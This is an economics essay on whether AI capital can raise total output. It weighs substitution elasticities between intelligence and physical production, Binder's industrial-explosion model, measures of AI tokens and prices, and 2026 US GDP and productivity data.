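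The estimated exponent depends heavily on which measure of computing one pairs with which measure of research. The benchmark measures that Douglas and Verstyuk study double every 2.5 to 3 years, which would imply an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 if computing doubled every two years. However, the computing power devoted to AI probably grew faster than computing as a whole. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, and Douglas and Verstyuk cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models doubled every six months over those years. With that doubling time, the benchmarks also imply an exponent of about 0.2.

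Research is also an unusual kind of intelligence work because each paper is supposed to contain something new. Most work in the intelligence sector doesn't have to be new. The ten-thousandth tax return is about as useful as the first, so returns to computing are probably higher for such work than for research. A count of papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough.

More importantly, the exponent of 0.2 applies when computing grows and the number of researchers doesn't, so it isn't an estimate of θ. In Douglas and Verstyuk's equation, doubling both computing and researchers doubles output, so the equivalent of θ is 1. If AI could do the researchers' work, more computing would supply both inputs, and output could grow almost in proportion to it. The bottom row of the table above is therefore a pessimistic case for an economy that has automated all its intelligence tasks.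 The 0.2 figure is more plausible for a period in which people still do most of the thinking.

### Tasks that people still do

Before full automation, intelligence output depends on both AI capital and the people doing the remaining tasks. Whether those people limit that output depends on how easily one intelligence task can replace another.

The next table applies Kording and Marinescu's equation for the intelligence sector to a growing stock of AI capital. The number of people in the sector stays the same, and θ is 1 so that diminishing returns don't obscure the effect. At the start, each automated task has as much AI capital as each remaining task has labour. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5 when they are complements and 2.2 when they are substitutes, which is the paper's baseline.

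| Growth in AI capital | Half of tasks automated, complements | Half of tasks automated, substitutes | 90% automated, complements | 90% automated, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 4.4-fold | 5.3-fold | 8.7-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 9.2-fold | 84-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 293-fold | 9.9-fold | 828-fold |
| Without limit | 2-fold | No limit | 10-fold | No limit |

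If the tasks AI does and the tasks people do are substitutes, people's slower work hardly matters, because customers switch to whatever AI can produce. If they are complements, people's slower work caps intelligence output, even without a shortage of physical output.

Both cases probably occur. Finished products are often substitutes, as when a cheap AI-written market report replaces an expensive one by a human analyst, but the steps in making one product usually aren't. Besides drafting a contract, someone has to find out what the client wants and take responsibility for the result, and extra drafts don't help with either. Kording and Marinescu's value of 2.2 comes from trade in similar physical goods, which is more like choosing between two market reports than preparing a contract.

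When tasks are complements, automating more of them can raise intelligence output far more than adding capital. In the table's case where AI does 90% of tasks and its capital has grown 1,000-fold, raising the automated share to 99% with the same capital and people would increase intelligence output about 48-fold. AI would take over most of the tasks that limit output, and people would concentrate on the few that remain. Training better models can therefore eventually add more output than running more copies of existing ones, as in *GATE*. Kording and Marinescu point out that after full automation, the elasticity between intelligence tasks no longer affects output.

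### Counting tokens and agents

Tokens are the easiest unit of AI work to count because providers already record them. But the counts behind Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold yearly growth probably include input as well as output tokens. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second. If requests averaged eight input tokens for each output token, only about 130 million of those would be output.

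Much of that output is also intermediate work that nobody reads. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates from this figure that they generated about a million output tokens per employee per day, which is far more than a person could read.

Tokens from different models aren't equivalent either. Some of Apple's software engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. An engineer who switched to the cheaper model could produce five times as many tokens without necessarily getting more done.

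Counting agents has the same problem. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's conversion, the chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 26 million workers. Some of the 75-fold gap may reflect growth in the number of chips, but an agent on a cheap model also uses far less computing power than Erdil and Besiroglu assume a human-level worker needs.

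### Completed tasks and the price of intelligence

Completed tasks are closer to what economists mean by output, but a quick email has to count for less than a week of programming. The usual solution is to start with revenue, which weights each task by what customers pay, and divide its growth by the change in the price of the same work.

Comparing AI prices over time is difficult because it requires deciding what counts as the same work. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares several methods using more than 21,000 list prices for text and code models. Tracking each model's own price from month to month gives a decline of only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. This misses most of the improvement, because developers rarely cut an existing model's price much and instead release a better model at a similar price. After adjusting for capability with benchmark scores,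 Zhu finds that the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59%.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds a much faster fall, with the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks dropping about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. Studies of this type follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, whereas Zhu's index covers models of all qualities, including expensive new ones. The two studies also cover different periods.

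For a year in which AI revenue doubles, the choice of price measure changes the estimated quantity more than tenfold:

| Price measure | Yearly fall in price | Implied growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own list price | 7% | 2.1-fold |
| Price per token, adjusted for capability | 40% | 3.3-fold |
| Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | 92% | 26-fold |

The top row is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out nearly all the improvement in the models. The bottom row is probably too high for the whole industry, because it would be right only if every customer moved to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appeared, and many pay for the best model available instead.

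Even the middle row is uncertain, because the adjustment depends on how far apart the models are in capability. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models barely changed. But under two of three statistical methods, the part of the price fall that comes from better models shrank by about half. Benchmarks can therefore rank models well but still be poor at measuring the capability gaps needed to calculate intelligence output.

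A lower price per token may also not make a job cheaper for the customer. If a new model costs 40% less per token but uses twice as many tokens on a job, the job costs 20% more. Zhu found no statistically clear fall in the quality-adjusted price per completed task. But the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months, and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's data. The result doesn't contradict the 13-fold fall.

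### Why revenue can lag behind quantity

Revenue alone leaves out work that customers don't pay for directly. Epoch AI thinks Google is probably the largest producer of tokens, mainly because of the AI summaries in its search results, which are free to read.

For paid work, revenue depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. The next table assumes the price of AI work falls to a quarter of its starting level in a year, the rate Kording and Marinescu report. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which customers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%.

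| Price elasticity of demand | Quantity of AI work | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubles | Halves |
| 1 | Rises 4-fold | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | Rises 5.3-fold | Rises 32% |
| 1.5 | Rises 8-fold | Doubles |

A company whose revenue grew by 32% could therefore be doing 5.3 times as much work as the year before. The extra work is worth less per unit, because customers buy the most valuable uses first and add others only as the price drops. Estimating intelligence output requires the increase in work, although an investor would care mainly about the increase in revenue.

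## Whether physical production limits total output

In Kording and Marinescu's model, total output levels off no matter how much intelligence a larger AI capital stock produces. This result depends on the assumptions that intelligence and physical output are complements and that physical output hardly grows. Nobody has measured how easily one can replace the other. How quickly physical output can grow depends mostly on whether AI learns to do physical work.

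### Where the figure of 0.6 comes from

Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.6, which is roughly the middle of the range that *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing.

Oberfield and Raval compare plants across the United States, where wages differ persistently between areas but machinery costs about the same everywhere. Where wages are 10% higher, plants use only about 3–5% more capital per worker, which implies an elasticity of 0.3–0.5. If plants could easily replace workers with machines, the difference would be much larger. Unusual local technology might cause high wages, so Oberfield and Raval repeated the estimate using only wage differences linked to outside causes such as climate, since people accept lower pay in pleasant places. The results were similar.

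Manufacturing as a whole is more flexible than a single plant, because customers switch to plants that rely less on labour when wages rise. In simplified form,

sector σ = (1 − χ) × plant σ + χ × ε

Here χ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much plants differ in their reliance on capital, and ε measures how strongly a plant's size responds to its costs. In 1987 the average values were about 0.43 for plant σ, 0.1 for χ and 2.9 for ε, which gives 0.68 for a typical industry. Shifts between industries raise the figure for all manufacturing to 0.72. By 2007 the manufacturing figure had fallen to 0.54.

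Applying this number to AI is a loose analogy, because it treats capital as the physical input and labour as the intelligence input. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) needs an elasticity between AI and workers for its model, and it gives a similar caveat, that Oberfield and Raval studied traditional capital.

The estimate also leaves out some ways an economy could adapt. If more expensive labour leads inventors to develop labour-saving methods, Oberfield and Raval show that the long-run elasticity lies between their estimate and 1. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they found a substantially higher elasticity in less-developed countries, so it isn't the same everywhere. Other economists' estimates for capital and labour include 0.84 for the whole US economy and 1.25 from a cross-country comparison.

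### The ceiling at different elasticities

To see how much this matters, measure physical, intelligence and total output relative to a base year, so that each starts at 1. The weight on physical output in the CES function then equals the physical sector's share of income in that year, s. If intelligence output grows without limit while physical output stays fixed, total output approaches

s^(1/ρ) = (1 / s)^(σ / (1 − σ))

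times its base-year level. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and a physical share of 40% gives a ceiling of 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 times base output.

Holding s, the physical sector's share of income, fixed makes the comparison fair because every row of a table then starts from the same economy. In Kording and Marinescu's fully automated baseline, this share is 46%. Raising σ to 0.9 while keeping the weight τ at 0.2 also lowers the share to 23%, which puts the ceiling at about 460,000 times starting output. Holding the share at 46% lowers the ceiling to about 1,000 times starting output.

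Estimates of the share vary. If 60% of work can be done from anywhere, as the pandemic figure for teleworking suggests, s is about 0.4. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, by Matthew Barnett, used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations. It found that 34% could be done remotely, which would put s at 0.66 if all tasks were equally valuable.

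| σ | Ceiling, s = 0.66 | Ceiling, s = 0.4 | Output after a thousandfold rise in intelligence, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 39 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 3,800 | 33 |
| 1 | None | None | 63 |
| 2 | None | None | 375 |

With s at 0.4, the fall in Oberfield and Raval's estimate of the elasticity from 0.72 to 0.54 would by itself lower the ceiling from about 11 times base output to about 3 times. With an elasticity of 0.84, the estimate for the whole economy, the ceiling is about 120 times base output. Differences in the elasticity that look modest in a study of factories therefore change the ceiling enormously.

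The last column is a better guide to what an economy would experience. After a thousandfold rise in intelligence, output is 33 times its starting level when σ is 0.9 and 63 times when σ is 1, although only the first case has a ceiling. When σ is 0.6, output has almost reached its ceiling. In practice, whether σ is nearer 0.6 or 0.9 matters more than whether it is just below or just above 1.

### Evidence from remote work

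Barnett tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work, which is close to the relevant pair of inputs. About a third of US workers switched to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic, and he argues that output should have collapsed if the two were strong complements. GDP fell about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working altogether. Fitting a CES function to US data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which Barnett says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

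That caution may be too mild. An accountant who moves from an office to a kitchen table still produces the same accounts, so the move doesn't replace physical output with intelligence output. Barnett acknowledges that many office tasks might always have been possible to do remotely, but replies that a larger remote share would also mean large gains from automation. That is true, but it changes s rather than σ, so it raises the ceiling on total output without removing it.

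A critique, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, adds that the tasks people moved online were probably the easiest ones to move, and that government stimulus held up output. It also shows why even a correct estimate of today's elasticity could mislead. In its model, customers switch easily between accountants and bricklayers, but each firm needs remote and in-person work in nearly fixed proportions. When remote work becomes cheap, customers switch to accounting, which uses more of it, so at first remote work seems to substitute easily for in-person work. Once most spending has moved to accounting, output is limited by the in-person work that accounting firms still need and cannot replace. In one version, σ starts at about 10, yet output levels off at 2.3 times its initial level.

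Oberfield and Raval's figure is also an average of flexibility within plants and shifts between them. If no further shifts between plants were possible, σ would fall towards the plant-level value of about 0.4. New technology could raise σ, for instance by letting online services replace more in-person visits.

Barnett also considers indirect evidence. A review of 682 estimates suggests an elasticity of about 4 between skilled and unskilled labour, after correcting for unpublished studies. But skilled work isn't always remote work, since surgeons have to be in the operating theatre. As a pessimistic case, he uses 0.5, a value economists have used for food and other goods. The critique traces this value to a guess in a paper on inflation, and cites near-zero estimates of how easily US industries replace one purchased input with another.

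The evidence from production seems more relevant than the evidence from the pandemic, and it favours complements. Even so, for half of the plausible range of σ, output could rise a great deal before the ceiling mattered.

In the pessimistic case, the ceiling on output also depends heavily on whether displaced remote workers change jobs. With σ at 0.5 and 34% of tasks remote, the ceiling is only 1.5 times base output if in-person work stays fixed. If half of the displaced workers take in-person jobs, in-person work increases by about a quarter, and the ceiling rises to nearly twice base output.

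### How fast factories could multiply

These ceilings all rise in proportion to physical output. In 2026 Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast physical output could grow if machines did all the work. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, which record what each US industry buys from every other.

The idea is easiest to see with one industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output requires a dollar of equipment and buildings, uses up 35 cents of materials and energy, and wears out 5 cents of capital. That leaves 60 cents for new capital, so the stock can grow 60% a year, which means doubling in about 1.2 years if firms reinvest continuously. Binder does the same for 398 industries at once:

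x = A × x + D × x + g × B × x

Here x lists each industry's output. For each dollar of output, table A gives the materials used up, table D the worn-out capital that must be replaced, and table B the capital needed for production. The solution is the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same, highest possible rate, g. The mathematician John von Neumann devised this kind of calculation.

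With free labour and today's operating hours, g is 0.61, or a doubling every 1.1 years. Binder then adds complications one at a time.

| Added assumption | Doubling time, current hours | Doubling time, factories staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing have to be built | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining needs twice the capital, and clean energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
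| Equipment takes a month to install and buildings six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The bottom row still means growth of 26% a year at current hours. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

Raw materials other than oil matter relatively little, because mining is only about 1% of output. Building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. With factories running day and night, an economy powered by solar panels and batteries would double in about 1.5 years, compared with 0.9 years for one that used fossil fuels at today's costs. Some of the assumptions are cautious, since Binder keeps the production methods of 2017, which firms designed for human workers.

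Today's economy also produces too little machinery for this kind of growth. Machinery accounts for 1.1% of US output and would have to reach about 17%. In the second part of the series, Binder models the transition, using electricity and other utilities as a proxy for the size of the economy because they are the slowest essential industry to expand. If society saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities double 4.3 years after full automation and double again 2.3 years later.

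### Past growth in capital and robots

These rates are far above the 3.4% a year at which US capital input grew from 1987 to 2024, but firms had little reason to build faster during that period. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most investment replaces worn-out capital, because additional factories would have no workers. The 3.4% rate is therefore a good basis for forecasting only while physical work needs people.

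Kording and Marinescu expect physical automation to lag partly because robot prices fall slowly. But the average industrial robot, at about $20,000, already costs less than a year's pay for most American workers, so price can't be the main thing limiting the use of robots. Binder blames the cost of programming every movement of a machine that can't see or think.

In his example, a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. At $300,000, it would take about 14 months, which many firms would still accept. The case for an industrial explosion therefore depends much more on whether such a robot could do the work than on its price.

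Binder thinks AI could also do physical work by controlling robots, once it can do every remote job. Operators have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons later began operating with them, so the hardware can do skilled work under competent control. This doesn't show that machines can work quickly and reliably on a building site or in a repair shop. Current AI-controlled robots fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

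Physical output might also rise before robots are ready. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI could direct human workers well enough to increase physical output tenfold within a few years, though they describe the work as a rough research note. In Kording and Marinescu's model with s at 0.4, better use of the same bodies and machines could raise total output tenfold only if σ were above 0.7. With σ at 0.6, the maximum gain is fourfold.

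### Objections to the industrial explosion

According to a post sharing Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculation assumes full automation and so can't be evidence that full automation will happen.

Some physical tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. This assumes that they live in the right place and have the right skills, but a former accountant can't immediately work as an electrician.

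The model of the transition may also miss narrow bottlenecks. It groups the economy into 71 industries, so it counts chip factories as part of a much larger electronics sector. Chip and memory makers already need years to add capacity, and a shortage of one component could delay many industries that have everything else they need.

Binder measures physical goods rather than GDP, which is a more basic problem for forecasts of total output. He avoids converting one into the other because the price of manufactured goods would collapse. He also accepts that human services would become expensive relative to goods. If people still wanted human teachers, carers and performers, and these services were complements to goods, human time would become a new limit on GDP. GDP could then grow far more slowly than factory output, even if factory output doubled every year.

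Although their conclusions differ, Binder's account and that of Kording and Marinescu therefore both imply that total output eventually grows at the pace of physical output if intelligence and physical output are complements. With σ at 0.6 and s at 0.4, the ceiling on total output is four times base output, and it rises to eight times once physical output doubles. That doubling takes 21 years at 3.4% growth, and four or five years in Binder's transition.

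### Observations that would separate the cases

The most direct test of complementarity is how the intelligence sector's share of income changes as intelligence gets cheaper. In the past, some sectors' shares of the economy have fallen as they became more productive, while others' have risen. Agriculture shrank to 1–2% of US GDP as mechanisation made farming far more productive. Powered looms and spinning machines also made Britain's textile industry far more productive, but it grew into a central part of the economy.

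Suppose the intelligence sector earns 60% of income and its output rises tenfold relative to physical output. Its share of income would fall to 24% if σ is 0.6 or to 54% if σ is 0.9, but would rise to 76% if σ is 1.5.

This test requires the income of the whole sector, including the pay of people who do intelligence work. AI companies' revenue is not a substitute, because it can rise while the sector's income falls. If AI companies take over $100 billion of office work and charge $20 billion for it, their revenue rises by $20 billion and the sector's income falls by $80 billion. The test also requires a price index for all intelligence work, because the price of AI can fall sharply while most of the work still costs as much as before.

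Employment is another sign of whether physical production limits output. In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation pushes workers into the physical sector if intelligence tasks substitute for one another more easily than for physical output. They cite research by Hampole and colleagues that implies the opposite for some occupations so far. Jobs in food preparation, for example, are shrinking as a share of employment because firms that don't use AI are growing more slowly. This may be only because AI has automated too little for the shift into physical work to appear.

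Rising prices for physical goods and work would fit both views at first. Kording and Marinescu expect physical work to become more valuable as intelligence becomes abundant. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and the wages of construction workers in the early years of an industrial explosion, and more people might even take factory jobs. If machines can do the work, high prices should then lead to a surge in production of machinery and electricity, with capital input growing much faster than 3.4% a year. If they can't, prices and wages should stay high while physical output grows at its usual pace.

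The Industrial Revolution offers a precedent for using such data to identify a bottleneck. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on Britain's escape from its dependence on land. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750. Land rents stayed nearly flat, though they would have soared if land had remained as essential as before. Coal and steam power had probably replaced much of what people had needed land for.

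## What output data show so far

Building a data centre raises GDP straight away through the work of construction firms, electricians and domestic suppliers, and the data centre raises GDP again later if customers use its AI to produce more. Headlines that credit AI with economic growth are usually about the construction, while the four views are mainly about the later effect.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, including $7 billion for imported chips and servers. Building it adds $3 billion to GDP once. If it then earns 40 cents a year per dollar invested, the return Wachter and Wachter think firms need, it could add about $4 billion a year while the equipment lasts.

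### The third quarter of 2026

BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports annual growth rates of 37.4% for investment in computers and related equipment, 9.6% for software investment and 12.7% for all business investment. An annual rate is what the quarter's growth would amount to if it continued for a year, so the 37.4% rate means computer investment rose about 8% between the second and third quarters.

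In November, BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth to 4.3%.

| Growth at an annual rate | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GDP in current dollars | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| GDP after inflation | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Consumer spending and private fixed investment, after inflation | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Gross domestic income, after inflation | – | 4.4% |

The revision raised growth in current dollars by only 0.6 points, so about a third of the total revision came from lower estimated prices rather than higher spending. Hanson (2026) reports in *Trump calls GDP "fake"* that software led the upward revision to business investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised a price index for software publishing. Gross domestic income, which adds up what people and firms earn, seems to confirm the higher figure, but BEA adjusts it for inflation with GDP's price index, so any error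 in software prices affects both measures.

One strong quarter is not enough to establish a trend. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives growth rates of 0.2%, 2.5% and 2.2% for the three quarters before it. With the revised 4.3% for the third quarter, growth averages about 2.3% over the four quarters. That is below the average of 3.1% since 1947 that economist James Hamilton reports in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites a model-based forecast of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

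### How GDP counts imported chips

BEA calculates GDP as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When a US firm installs a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. US GDP doesn't change, because its formula subtracts imports to remove the foreign production counted in investment.

Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, finds in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted. The comparison is rough, because both categories include products unrelated to AI. It also leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which relies much more on domestic work. AI investment therefore probably added a modest amount to growth,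 net of imports.

Imported AI equipment is subtracted from GDP as an import, but it also raises investment by about as much, or inventories if it is still in a warehouse. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, overlooks this offset when it concludes that AI investment is holding the US economy back. It cites an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth. Hamilton attributes most of the pickup in growth from the second quarter to inventories.

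Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew 5.8%. Economists often use this figure to judge underlying demand, but it doesn't measure growth in US production, because it includes spending on imported chips without subtracting the imports.

Errors in chip prices mostly cancel out in GDP. If official statistics miss part of the improvement in an imported chip, they understate investment and imports by the same amount. But they also understate the AI capital stock, so some of the output it later produces will look like a rise in total factor productivity.

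*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, to estimate the effect of the whole build-out on demand. In the simulation, the build-out alone raises GDP by only about 0.3%, because firms import most of the equipment. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the gain to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The GDP gains are changes in its level, not its yearly growth rate, so one can't subtract them from 4.3%. The model implies a similar loss if both booms end.

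### Housing and other construction

The US economy was already close to full employment, so AI construction has to draw some of its workers and materials from other projects, which economists call crowding out. Since October 2024, real spending on data-centre construction has risen 153%, while spending on housing construction has fallen nearly 13% and on factories nearly 40%, according to Krugman's *Crowding Out America* (2026). Krugman attributes part of the fall in factory construction to changes in federal policy, including the end of support for green energy.

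The pattern extends beyond construction. Business investment outside AI-related categories is below its recent peak, according to Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026). Business investment outside computers and software has also fallen as a share of GDP, as Chinn shows in Econbrowser's *The Marginal Efficiency of Investment Equation Interpreted in 2024-26* (2026).

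AI investment can crowd out other investment by raising interest rates. AI equipment wears out so fast that a one-point rise in the required return adds only 2.5% to the amount it must earn each year. A house wears out much more slowly. If it loses 2% of its value a year and the owner borrows at 6%, its yearly cost is 8% of its price, and a one-point rise in the interest rate increases that cost by 12.5%. Higher rates therefore affect housing much more than data centres. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that investment in data centres pushes rates up, though weaker housing investment offsets this for now. Chinn expects AI investment to become more sensitive to rates as the largest firms borrow more.

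Data centres also compete with homebuilders for workers. Residential contractors cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while non-residential contractors added 80,600 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*). Pay at non-residential electrical contractors rose 6.7% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.6% at residential ones. The accounting firm KPMG found that this was the widest gap since at least 2000.

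The slow growth in residential pay could mean that homebuilders need fewer electricians. Ken Simonson, chief economist of a contractors' association, blames the housing slump mostly on high mortgage rates and house prices. But in a September survey covering nine trades, an average of 47% of homebuilders reported labour shortages, up from 42% in April 2025. Pay also doesn't always rise when workers are scarce. KPMG found that when immigration enforcement reduced the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013, the affected counties built fewer homes and new-home prices rose 12–17%, but construction wages didn't rise.

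Mortgage rates and AI aren't fully separate explanations either, since AI investment helps keep rates high. The evidence supports some crowding out, but not Krugman's stronger claim that AI is crowding out investment in everything else.

The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that US manufacturing capacity has grown almost only in industries that make computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which produce about 3% of manufacturing output. Capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level. Where demand from AI building is strongest, prices and imports have risen instead. These data don't show the surge in machinery production that Binder expects, but he expects it only once machines can do nearly all the work.

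### Signs of a production effect

If AI capital is already helping people produce more, output per hour should be rising faster. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest rate since 2020. Over the year it rose 2.4%, revised up from the 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
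|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects earlier causes. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing rapidly. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

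Furman sees the beginnings of a small productivity gain from AI but calls the signs debatable. Productivity growth also differed widely across the economy over the past year, with productivity rising 5.0% at nonfinancial corporations and falling 0.1% in manufacturing.

Growth accounting gives a rough idea of how large the effect of AI capital could be. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, the rental value of AI computing used in the United States averaged 0.5% of GDP over 2024 and 2025. Computing power roughly tripled, so its contribution to growth in 2025 was about

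0.5% × ln 3 = 0.55%

About half of the computing went to training and research, leaving roughly 0.3 percentage points for work that customers could use. This estimate assumes that the rental value of the computing matches what it adds to output, which may not be true if firms are buying far ahead of demand.

Surveys of workers point to a gain of similar size. In the US survey that Bick and colleagues use, the share of work hours that generative AI saves has grown by about 0.5 percentage points a year since late 2024. BLS puts labour's share of output at 52.7%, so if people used all the saved time to produce more, it would add nearly 0.3 percentage points to annual output growth. The two estimates could easily agree by chance. Workers may overestimate the time they save, and some may use it for longer breaks.

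Even if both estimates are right, a gain of 0.3 percentage points would be hard to see, because BLS's latest revision to productivity growth over the past year was the same size.

### Revenue as a measure of output

AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than GDP, and Carollo and colleagues find that firms that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. But revenue and gross output both include the value of what a firm buys from others, whereas GDP counts only the value each firm adds. Neither therefore measures how much these firms contribute to GDP.

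Adding the revenue of AI companies to that of cloud providers counts what AI companies pay for cloud services twice. If an AI company sells $100 million of services and pays a cloud provider $60 million to run its models, their combined revenue is $160 million, but the AI company's customers have bought only $100 million of services.

How an AI subscription affects GDP also depends on who buys it. A subscription bought for private use counts as consumption and enters GDP directly. If a law firm buys the same subscription, it is a business cost, like paper or electricity. The AI company's value added goes up, but the law firm's goes down by the same amount unless the firm serves more clients or saves money elsewhere. GDP rises only if the firm produces more, or if the people and equipment it no longer needs produce something extra elsewhere.

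Sales to foreign customers count as exports and raise US GDP even if no American firm becomes more productive. Any productivity gain shows up in the customer's country. Revenue is therefore better evidence that customers value AI than of how much AI has raised total output.

### What the four views predicted

The views differ most about the long run, and only two of them imply a number for the mid-2020s.

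| View | Expected effect at this stage |
|---|---|
| Output rises to a ceiling | Gains that get smaller as AI capital grows, with no figure for a particular year |
| AI capital makes growth much faster | Possibly little until AI can do most work, then a sharp acceleration |
| The effect is small | About 0.1 percentage points of GDP growth a year |
| Investment reveals a larger gain | About 0.8 percentage points a year on average until 2030 in the moderate scenario |

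The rough estimate of 0.3 points is above Acemoglu's, but his covers a total gain over ten years, and that gain could arrive early and then fade. It is below Wachter and Wachter's, but much of the equipment they count is still on order or under construction.

The data count against a literal reading of Wachter and Wachter's model, in which AI productivity jumps just before 2024 and firms expand their capital within a year. On that reading, nearly all of the moderate scenario's 5% gain should have arrived by now. That would be about 1.8 percentage points a year over less than three years, or three-quarters of recent productivity growth, which is hard to believe when so few firms use AI intensively. A 5% gain by 2030 is still possible if it arrives more gradually.

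Labour's share of output is 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Models of full automation predict a falling share, but the share had been declining for decades before generative AI. The decline is also consistent with Kording and Marinescu's model, in which labour's share can fall during automation and recover later.

More years of data will help only if economists can estimate how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Productivity growth differed by 0.8 percentage points a year between the two most recent business cycles, as much as the entire effect of AI in the moderate scenario, and the difference seems to have little to do with AI. Comparing industries or firms that adopted AI at different times could avoid this problem, but firms that adopted early may already have been growing faster.

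Chips also take time to become productive. A chip may sit unused for months until a building with power is ready, and firms then have to reorganise work around the software, as they did with personal computers. Weak productivity growth in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of the chips that firms bought that year.

Some of the gain may never appear in GDP. If a person who used to pay $200 for a translation gets one from a free chatbot, measured spending on translation falls by $200. GDP recovers when the translator finds other paid work, but it still leaves out the value of the free translation.
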